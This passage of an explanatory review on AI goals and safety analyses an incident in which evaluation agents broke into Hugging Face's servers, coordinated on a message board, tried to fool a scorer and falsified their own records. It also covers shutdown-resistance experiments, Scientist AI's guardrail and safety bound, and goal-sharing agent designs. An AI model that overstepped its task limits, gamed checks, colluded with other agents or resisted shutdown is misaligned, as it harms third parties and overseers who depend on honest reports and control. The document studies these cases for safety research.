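| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

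At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the top two reasons. When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The emphasis on the scorer makes sense because many agents were already confident that their task had no solution to steal. But the investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely, and the model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that had carried out the attack.

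The agents were trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not running. An agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it had worked out. An observer who knew that the agents wanted to pass, but not what they believed about the scoring, would have expected them to submit their flags on the first night and stop. Bellot and colleagues proved that knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its choices when its beliefs are unknown. Here, the agents' false belief about the scoring made the difference between a minor case of cheating and an attack on another company.

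### Too much effort on the task

One explanation is that the agents pursued their task too hard. If so, we would expect them to misbehave mostly when legitimate methods fail, and to ignore anything that doesn't help them pass.

The tasks fit this well. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Part of the difference may arise because an agent that solves its task stops, while a stuck one has longer to find the board. Agents also showed some sign of losing interest. The agent that did the most to coordinate the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and seemed to drop the attack when other agents found no connection. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have stopped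 running.

The agents pursued a passing score, which isn't quite the task they were given. Under their instructions, only the specified flaw would count, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Even the goal of passing doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt but might help the others learn about the scorer. Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose. One that still had a large budget hesitated before writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another planned a similar experiment but called it off after estimating perhaps a 20% risk of failure for a benefit of under 5%. These agents were still weighing their own results,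 but agents also regularly shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

### Influence from other agents

Perhaps the agents attacked Hugging Face because other agents were doing it. If so, agents that found the board should behave differently from agents that had the same task and budget but didn't find it.

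The timing suggests that the agents had some influence on one another. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but wrote that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Agents could also restrain one another. One that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the board for permission, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person.

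Yet agents running the same model on similar tasks can also have the same idea independently. For example, two agents seem to have separately invented personal mailboxes on the board within about five hours of each other. And news of a way into Hugging Face would attract even an agent that cared only about its own score. Because the agents could influence each other through the board, the fact that nearly all of them failed in the same way is weak evidence about error-incoherence, which has to be measured across independent attempts. To measure the board's influence, OpenAI would have to give agents impossible tasks with and without a message board, or with a board full of messages urging restraint. Neither team reports having done this.

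### Habits from training

If the behaviour was a habit, it should have become more common during training as it earned reward, and it should continue in situations where it no longer helps.

OpenAI reports that in May 2026, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload the file. In another exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no proper way to do so. It gained control of parts of the system it wasn't supposed to touch, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident and found that this sort of probing had increased. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as passing on data, had risen sharply.

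That model, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, ran about 95% of the agents involved. Its training had overlapped with the earlier message board. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the improvised communication grew out of this training. A habit of working together could explain why agents helped one another for no gain.

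Nobody has tested whether the behaviour continues when it no longer helps, but a devaluation experiment like those on rats could. OpenAI could tell agents that the scorer accepts any correct flag, however they got it, and see whether the agents still try to break into other systems.

OpenAI's closest test changed the agents' general instructions instead. In preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to compromise systems outside its task could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products, which encourage it to stay within bounds. A rigid habit wouldn't change so much, but OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it had locked away the research model after the incident.

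### A lasting goal of the model's own

The most alarming possibility is that the model had a goal that would outlast the test. If so, it would seek the same outcome across unrelated tasks, use its access for things that had nothing to do with its score, continue after it was sure of passing, and hide from people who might stop it.

Two-thirds of the agents in the table showed a general interest in infrastructure or login details, as instrumental convergence would predict, but these were also useful for cheating on the test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting round automated checks but rarely about avoiding detection by people. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. This shows they gave little weight to stopping the attack, but one agent explained that reporting exposed login details wasn't its task, which does little to suggest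 a secret plan.

A lasting goal therefore has the least support of the four explanations, although the evidence can't rule it out. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators don't know, so nobody saw what they would have done once they felt sure of passing. A desire to pass and a false belief about the scorer best explain what the agents were trying to do. Training probably made them more willing to break rules and cooperate, and the board let them do so on a large scale. On this reading, the agents were partly goal-driven, and their main goal came from the test.

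### What the investigators could see

This reading depends heavily on OpenAI, which agreed the questions with the investigators and set the dates they could examine. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence for habits comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and say that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions except where they note it. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

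The roughly 285 records OpenAI first provided covered only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack. From a larger set, the investigators learned that agents had falsified entries in their own records. They found such entries in about 7% of the records, all apparently small tests. Agents showed much less interest in disguising their written reasoning, which makes it somewhat more trustworthy as evidence, but a model's written reasons may still differ from what caused it to act.

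The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answers would help show whether the agents acted from habit or from lasting goals.

### Experiments on resisting shutdown

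Controlled experiments can rule out explanations that an incident leaves open. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they were told that running it again would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

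Self-preservation could explain why the models resisted shutdown, but so could the instruction to solve the problems, which conflicted with the shutdown. The researchers therefore changed the instructions. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the models were told to allow shutdown even if it interrupted their work, but fell to 2% when the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

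Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were still ambiguous. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would allow a more capable system to replace them. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing this. This is good evidence that most of the resistance in those models came from confusion about conflicting instructions rather than a wish to survive.

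Thorstad adds that the experiment used only one task, in which continuing to run did no significant harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but sees little reason to conclude that future systems would resist when their actions threatened a catastrophe.

Ambiguity explains much less of the Hugging Face attack. The agents' instructions specified which flaw they had to use, and agents repeatedly wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some considered whether the attack was ethical and then went ahead. Clearer instructions might still have helped, as OpenAI's later tests suggest, but mainly by giving the agents a stronger reason to respect a limit they had already recognised.

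### Anecdotes and intentions

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading intentions into striking examples of AI behaviour. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. For example, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She might have invented a name for it, or she might have labelled the water and the bird separately.

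Many lines in the Hugging Face records could lead readers into the same mistake. One agent reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and others described their experiments as altruistic or as sacrifices. Language models learn from text by people, who use such words to express feelings and motives, so a model could produce the words without having either. The investigators also chose their quotations from more than a thousand records, many of them millions of tokens long, so the quotations may not be typical. Comparisons across many agents, such as the one between solved and unsolved tasks, are much better evidence of what drove the agents than any single quotation.

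The harm was the same whether the agents had a lasting goal, a bad habit or nothing that deserves to be called an intention. Hugging Face lost control of private data and had to replace stolen login details. OpenAI could justify cutting its test systems off from the internet without deciding which explanation was right.

Choosing other remedies requires some idea of the cause. If the agents only wanted to pass, removing impossible tasks and explaining the scoring would prevent many such attacks. If training gave them a habit of breaking rules, OpenAI would have to stop rewarding that habit. If they mostly followed one another, OpenAI would have to keep them apart or train them to distrust unofficial messages. None of these changes would be enough if a model had a lasting goal of its own, which it could hide during later tests.

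## The safety case for predictors without goals

The argument from instrumental convergence applies only to systems with goals, so people might avoid the danger by building systems that have none. Rohin Shah makes this case, starting from his view that an intelligent system need not have goals. If goals were a mathematical consequence of intelligence, the only route to safety would be to make sure those goals were good. But if AI systems will have goals only because people build them that way, people could look for designs that do the same work without goals.

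Shah suggests that a person could decide each day what an AI system should do, and the system would plan only for that day. A system could also imitate how a person would act, follow social norms, or ask for guidance when it was unsure between very different options. Shah argues that nobody knows enough to rule such systems out, but he doesn't claim to know how to build safe versions of them, and he thinks very powerful planning over even one day would probably be unsafe.

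Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, replied that he was about equally pessimistic about systems with and without goals. He argued that a system that relies on people for direction inherits their errors and may do nothing to protect them from manipulation. A system with the fixed goal of doing what wiser, better-informed people would want could keep to that goal even if real people became corrupted. Shah answered that any goal has to come from people, and that people could tell an obedient system to defer to their wiser selves. Dai replied that people might be corrupted before that was possible. Shah accepted that a goal-directed system could solve this problem and that it was unclear whether a system without goals could.

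Dai also doubted that imitation avoids goals. To predict what a goal-directed person would do in a new situation, an imitator seemingly has to reason towards the same goal. Shah thought the imitator would still differ from an agent with that goal. An assistant that helps someone with one project, and switches when the person does, has less reason to protect itself or gather resources for the first project. Another commenter pointed out that a more capable person gets better at achieving personal aims, while a more capable imitator only gets better at imitating the original person.

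### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for an AI without goals is Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts, one that would generate theories to account for data and another that would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The paper suggests using the system to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

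In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a partly formal argument that the central component, the Predictor, would be safe. The Predictor takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns a probability that the statement is true. They call it disinterested because its training does not reward it for the effects of its predictions.

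The first step is to separate claims from facts in the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something, with the source, place and date. For instance, the data might record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. This record is true even though the claim is false. The format also turns text that isn't a claim, such as "Hello!", into a statement that can be true or false, such as "Yoshua said 'Hello!'"

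Whenever the data record that someone made a claim, training also makes the Predictor estimate whether the claim is true. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose half of such products are safe, and that all companies with safe products and 90% of companies with unsafe ones say their product is safe. A system that imitates companies will call the product safe 95% of the time. A system that estimates the truth should give a probability of 0.5 / 0.95, or about 53%, that it is safe, because the company's statement is very weak evidence.

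The second step is to train the Predictor to approximate a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach by updating its initial beliefs on the data. The initial beliefs, called the *prior*, cover possible causal explanations of the world and favour shorter ones. If *P*₀ is the prior and *D* the data, the target answer to question *y* in context *x* is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*).

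The training objective measures how far the Predictor's answers are from this target and is zero only when they match it on every question. Nobody could calculate the target exactly, so a second network, the Explainer, generates explanations made up of intermediate statements that bear on the question. For a mathematical conjecture, these statements might be the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over several explanations.

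Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends only on the prior, the data and the range of explanations considered, and not on what the answer will cause. An honest answer can therefore be wrong. They prove that, with enough computing power, the Predictor will rarely give confident answers that the evidence doesn't support, but the proof assumes that training brings the Predictor ever closer to the posterior on the questions people ask.

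The third requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that nothing in training may reward a version of the Predictor for the effects of its predictions. The data stay fixed throughout a training run. Developers may not choose between versions based on which one leads to better results in the world, or even which makes fewer errors after release. If they later observe what a prediction caused, they may add this to the data for a future run. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of an action, including the effects of publishing its own forecasts.

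### The guardrail

The final step is a check on what leaves the system. Ordinary software around the Predictor, called the *scaffold*, asks it how likely some harm *H* is if the answer goes out and how likely *H* is if it doesn't. The scaffold compares the two using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

increase in risk = log-odds(*H* if released) − log-odds(*H* if withheld)

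If the increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm. If the risk of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold (from 1:99 to 3:7), so the user would get no prediction.

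The threshold applies to relative increases, so an answer that raised a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 would count as much as one that raised it from 1% to about 9%. The scheme also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. If a doctor needs the answer to treat a patient, withholding it may do harm, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

The same Predictor answers the question and judges whether the answer is dangerous, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm would weaken its own guardrail. This is the failure the safety argument addresses.

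### The safety bound

Designers first choose a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit, as judged by the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands by their score on the training objective, so that predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. Their main theorem is

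P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's weights are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This bound holds at every stage of training.

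The proof takes only a few lines, because it assumes that *C* exists and then adds up the bands. Whether the result is reassuring depends on how small *C* and *R* are. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly in practice, though they offer reasons for expecting both to be small.

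They expect *R* to be small because they consider only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large errors. Their example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 bad replies to each user, a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

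However, errors of this kind often aren't independent. A predictor that failed to recognise one form of manipulation might make all 10,000 errors for that single reason. If 1% of predictors had this flaw, 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and that dangerous predictors could be far less rare if harmful errors lay along directions in which predictors can vary widely with little effect on their training score. So the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ illustrates how rare coordinated errors might be, but gives little idea of the true value of *R*.

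Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harmful predictors. The share of harmful predictors could grow only through an accidental link between danger and something that training does respond to. One possible link is an inner optimiser, the kind of learned planner that researchers found in the Sokoban network. An optimiser with its own goal could produce many coordinated errors without a separate accident for each. They reply that it would still have to depart from the posterior in a rare pattern that training never rewards. The Sokoban network is also weak evidence against them, since its training rewarded the results of its moves. But consequence-invariance doesn't rule out a goal arising as a by-product of learning to predict.

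Tests could more easily show that *R* is too large than that it is small. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would prove little, because people would use accurate predictors and random weights almost never produce one. For *C*, researchers could check whether the quantities that guide training, such as the slope of the objective, help identify dangerous predictors within a band. If so, training might be concentrating on dangerous predictors by accident.

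Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler argument for readers who don't accept these claims. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, so a system that would be safe with the exact posterior should become safe in the limit. This argument doesn't need *C* or *R* to be small, but it provides no assurance about a predictor that is short of the limit, as any real one would be.

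Even the exact posterior is safe only if the guardrail also limits the risk that builds up over many answers. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the odds of harm by 5%, too little to trigger the guardrail. If these effects multiply, the 100 answers together raise the odds about 130-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat safety over a whole deployment as an additional assumption that designers would have to check. They mention the option of a fixed risk budget that each released answer partly uses up.

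### What the safety case leaves out

The 2026 paper specifies what the data preparation must achieve but contains no finished algorithm for it. This is a large gap, because somebody has to decide which records are facts. The rule is to treat a record as a claim unless it is a measurement, a program's output or a proof. Even so, a mislabelled measurement would enter the data as a fact the Predictor must accept.

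The theorem defines danger by the posterior, not by what is true, so a perfectly honest Predictor may approve the release of a toxic chemical if the data contain no sign that it is toxic. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from such honest mistakes, and they assume that nobody has selected the data to steer the results. They also exclude deliberate misuse, in which someone uses honest predictions to do harm, although the guardrail should stop some of it, as in LawZero's example of the toxin.

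The theorem does not cover attacks through cleverly written questions either, though LawZero expects the design to resist some of them. The system would treat the text "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, and its training gives it no reason to obey them. The theorem also does not cover several interacting Predictors or an agent that uses the Predictor as a component.

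LawZero acknowledges that the Predictor would have no moral concerns either. It could estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle, but unlike a rule-following or virtue-based agent, it wouldn't be motivated by the answer. This leaves Dai's objection largely unanswered. If asked, a Predictor could warn people that a plan would probably go wrong, but it would protect them from their own bad judgement only where they had already defined the harm and set the guardrail to prevent it.

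### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor that influences events can become more accurate by making them easier to predict. LawZero compares such a predictor to a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict the result. He could forecast that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose.

Publishing a forecast can also make it true without any such intention. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the public expects it to survive, but a 90% chance if the public expects it to fail, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. A published forecast of either 2% or 90% would be right.

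Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the system answer as if it didn't exist or couldn't affect the world. Its forecasts would then give it no way to steer events. However, such a forecast could be wrong once people had read it. For example, if a bank were in some trouble, an accurate forecast of a 20% risk of failure might alarm customers enough to raise the risk to 60%.

The 2026 design instead treats the release of a forecast as an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate. The scaffold looks for a forecast that stays correct after its release:

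*q* = probability of the event if the system publishes *q*

If several values satisfy this, as with the first bank, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit criteria, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. If none does, it publishes the value that comes closest. The choice still influences the outcome, since publishing 2% rather than 90% helps determine whether the first bank survives, but it is made in software that people can check.

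Consequence-invariance is supposed to stop the Predictor from learning to make such choices itself. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the marker to position 5 without ever being wrong, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

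The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. If two futures share the same past and the prior treats them alike, training must not favour a predictor for bringing about one rather than the other. In the example, left and right are mirror images, so a predictor that respects the symmetry must give a step to the right from position 3 the same chance as a step to the left from position −3. The predictor that steers towards 5 fails because it gives the first step a 75% chance and the second 25%. A predictor that steers towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image.

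This requirement applies to the training process, not to each predictor it produces, so even-handed training can still produce a predictor with lopsided errors. The protection also depends on the symmetries available, a caveat that Bengio and colleagues call critical and say they haven't analysed. Outcomes such as a bank failing or surviving usually have no exact mirror image, so the definition may rule out less in practice than it does on the line. The informal rule against rewarding effects still applies in those cases and removes the direct incentive to steer.

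### Goals learned from people

Language models first learn by continuing text that people wrote, and much of that text expresses goals, including self-preservation. Lu and Bengio suggest that imitation could explain some misbehaviour that doesn't help with the user's task, such as agents breaking safety rules to protect other agents. LawZero cites an Anthropic finding that training a model on text that mentions bad behaviour makes it more likely to behave that way.

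Recording text as something someone said should reduce this risk. The Predictor would use a person's threat or plea as evidence about that person, rather than learn to produce similar text as its own answer. Dai's point about imitation still applies in part, since predicting a schemer may require working out what a schemer would do. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor would model agents in this way, but argue that working out someone else's plan is different from carrying it out. A chess commentator, for example, can work out White's best move without wanting White to win.

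The separation could fail if the Predictor learned the wrong meaning of "true". Most of its data would be things people said, so it might instead estimate what well-informed people would say is true. Such people are usually right, so the mistake could be hard to notice until they were wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the correct meaning because a single fact, such as a property of a chemical, can explain measurements and statements from many sources, but they describe this as an assumption to test. They also concede that they have only partly solved the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a system to report what it internally represents as true. The Explainer puts reasons into words, but a network could contain information that never appears in those words.

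### Agency in the surrounding software

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent. It could list a million possible actions, ask the Predictor which one would most probably double a company's profits, and carry out that action. The Predictor would still have no goal, but the whole system would, and the argument from instrumental convergence would apply to it. Bengio and colleagues also say that next-word predictions could in principle be recovered from the Predictor. Someone could therefore rebuild the kind of imitator the design was supposed to avoid by repeatedly asking the Predictor which word a particular person would write next.

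Bengio and colleagues reply that agency is safer where people can see it. In their design, the scaffold would take all actions, such as searching databases and running programs, under criteria that people had written and checked. The Predictor could learn from the results of tool use only as evidence. If training also shaped which tools the system used, it would have to reward choices for making predictions more accurate, not for changing the world. Lu and Bengio describe a scaffold that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and fixed thresholds then determine whether to install it, ask a person or stop.

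This makes the goal visible, but a visible goal may still have effects that nobody foresees. Anyone can read an instruction to maximise profit, but the resulting plan may be as hard to understand as any other capable agent's. The guardrail would block only harms that the designers had defined. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm robust enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the problem of making AI safe. They say that their own definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, not what the Predictor learns. That defence works for the Predictor alone, but it is much weaker when an agent searches for plans that the guardrail will accept.

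Such a search can exploit any mistake the guardrail makes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000, and an agent submits 1,000 different dangerous plans. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one plan gets through. A capable agent might do better by learning which plans the guardrail misjudges. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Lu and Bengio would also add other protections, including limits on what the agent can access, independent checks, and monitoring that the agent can't detect.

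### Whether predictors can compete

Even a safe predictor might matter little if agents are more useful. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will have strong reasons to turn AI systems that only give information into systems that act. A system that must wait for a person to approve each stock trade will lose to one that trades by itself. Gwern also argued that agents would be better at learning, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem. On this view, a system that can't act would eventually be worse even at answering questions.

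Shah agrees that people will probably build goal-directed systems by default. People have goals, and it is efficient to delegate most decisions to an AI system that is much more intelligent than its user. Searching for ways to reach a goal can also turn up methods no person had thought of, such as AlphaGo's 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Dai adds that groups might find it easier to cooperate through an AI whose goal they had all verified, and that people might trust explicit goals more than a system under a distant stranger's control.

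But Shah points out that only the combination of person and AI needs to pursue the person's goals. He also thinks a system that might cause a catastrophe is less attractive economically if its developers recognise the risk. Developers in a race could still underestimate the risk or accept it.

Eric Drexler proposed another way to get the benefits of advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design computer chips, and another look for faults in those designs. Some services would develop new ones, so AI research could speed up without any single system pursuing a long-term goal. Drexler thought such services could together do anything a superintelligent agent could.

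This answers part of Gwern's argument. A chip-design service can search widely, run simulations and decide how long to spend on each option, all within its task. It may be goal-directed while it works, but it gives no weight to anything after the design is finished, so it lacks the scale that Ngo listed among the traits of a dangerous agent. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues' design could gain some of the advantages of choosing what to compute, as long as training rewarded only more accurate predictions. Their system would give up learning from rewards for the results of its actions in the world.

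Services are less competitive when a task requires many quick decisions that depend on one another, as in running a company or defending a computer network. Someone has to coordinate the services, and a human may be too slow. Replacing the human with an AI system brings back the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Developers have so far behaved as Gwern predicted. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues observed that by 2025 the leading companies were focusing on general-purpose agents. This is good evidence about what developers find profitable, but weaker evidence that services couldn't do the same work, since the companies hadn't put as much effort into services.

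Scientist AI may therefore have better prospects as a guardrail than as a replacement for agents. It wouldn't have to outperform them, only judge their proposals well and quickly enough to be worth the cost. That cost could still be high. TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that the aim was to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. LawZero started with about $30 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments have since committed C$300 million, which will pay for researchers and computing. A guardrail also protects people only from agents whose developers choose to install it.

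### Experimental evidence

LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a trained Predictor. Bengio and colleagues list tests of the data preparation, the Predictor's caution and their assumptions about language as future work. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said that researchers were still building the system.

In the experimental paper that LawZero lists, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues tested existing language models. They set some of a model's activations to zero or added random noise while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence had been affected. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of change. Developers have set activations to zero during training, so Fornasiere and colleagues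 discuss whether a model might be able to tell when it is in training. This matters for any safety test that relies on a system behaving the same way in training and in use, but the experiments don't test whether the Predictor would work.

Researchers could start testing the design on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues want the real Predictor trained from scratch, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. But they suggest that training an existing model further with their method could provide early evidence. Researchers could ask the resulting model questions on which popular claims and measurements disagree, and see which it follows. They could also put it in a simple world like the line with the moving marker, where many forecasts are equally accurate, and check whether its forecasts keep pushing events towards the same outcome.

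## The safety case for systems only partly driven by goals

A pure predictor avoids the dangers of having goals by not acting. Some researchers want systems that do act, but without pursuing one fixed objective. In one family of designs, several goals compete with each other and with processes that serve no goal, and the goals can change. In another, the system often acts because a rule, role or virtue calls for it. Both are partly goal-driven, but the arguments for their safety are quite different.

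### Goals that share control

Ben Goertzel has developed designs of the first sort for many years. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he describes one of them, PRIMUS, as running partly on top-level goals and partly on other processes, including spontaneous self-organisation. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do any intellectual task a person can.) He expects such a system, as it learns, to revise the goals its designers gave it, along with its software and perhaps its hardware.

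Most reinforcement learning keeps the reward function separate from the system that pursues it. Goertzel, in *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, prefers to store it inside the system, alongside the other things the system thinks about. In OpenCog, a software platform he works on, a system could refine its own idea of what deserves reward through either goal-directed reasoning or background activity that has no goal.

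A recent design for chat agents shows how the parts could fit together. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, give the agent a list of needs, such as being competent, reducing uncertainty, staying within legitimate bounds and caring for the user. The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable band, much as a body regulates its temperature. The further a need falls short, the stronger the urge to do something about it:

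urge = importance × φ(target − current level)

Here φ is a function that can make large gaps count disproportionately more than small ones. If φ squared the gap, for example, a need five times as far from its target would produce 25 times the urge.

Target bands give the agent a reason to stop. An agent that maximised care for its user might never leave the user alone, just as Bostrom's imaginary agent never stopped checking its count of 32 paperclips. But a band doesn't remove every reason to gather resources, so the design's safety still depends partly on how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that looked far enough ahead might want spare computing power to keep its needs within their bands next year.

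The needs also set six *modulators*, such as arousal and focus, which govern how quickly, carefully or boldly the agent thinks. This happens before the agent interprets what the user has said, so it may treat the same message differently at different times. When a need is urgent, the agent is more likely to respond quickly to that need alone, while a calmer state lets it compare several actions against all its goals. An observer would have to know both what the agent's needs are and their current state to predict its reply.

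That state should be easier to see in this design than in an ordinary language model. The agent stores its needs and modulators explicitly, and it picks an abstract action, such as "empathise, then clarify", before it writes any text. A record of these choices could show why the agent replied as it did, as long as the text carries out the chosen action.

### Intelligence before goals

Goertzel draws on the idea of *open-ended intelligence*. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) propose it in *Open Ended Intelligence* as an alternative to the usual definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They object that this definition ignores the intelligence needed to work out what the problem is before anyone can solve it. They argue that giving the system a universal goal wouldn't help, because any actions that served one part of the goal would damage another.

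Open-ended intelligence is the process by which agents come to exist and acquire goals. Many small parts interact, some interactions recur because the parts fit together, and the recurring patterns form a system with its own boundaries and values. Weinbaum and Veitas compare this to how a market price forms. Buyers and sellers agree on different prices at first, but the prices converge as information spreads, even if nobody aimed for the final price. Once a quantity has settled and the system resists changes to it, that quantity starts to look like a goal.

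They suggest measuring this kind of intelligence by combining how well the parts fit together with how many different states the whole can take. The measure doesn't include success at any goal. It needs both components because parts that don't affect one another don't form a system, and a system whose parts all do the same thing can take few states.

On Goertzel's account, an open-ended intelligence has two basic drives. *Individuation* is the drive to keep existing as the individual it is, and *self-transcendence* is the drive to become something its earlier self couldn't have understood. He thinks no such intelligence would cover the universe with paperclips, because doing so would satisfy neither drive. He allows that a paperclip maximiser might be possible, but would class it with atom bombs as a rogue physical process rather than a general intelligence, though it would be just as dangerous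 under either label.

Individuation is also close to self-preservation, one of the drives Omohundro warned about. Unlike the chess robot, an open-ended system would have that drive whatever else it was doing.

Self-organisation does not guarantee good results either. Weinbaum and Veitas note that a cancerous cell can be as stable as a healthy one while it disrupts the organ around it. An AI's values could likewise settle into a stable pattern that harms the people around it.

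### Derived goals that outlive their purpose

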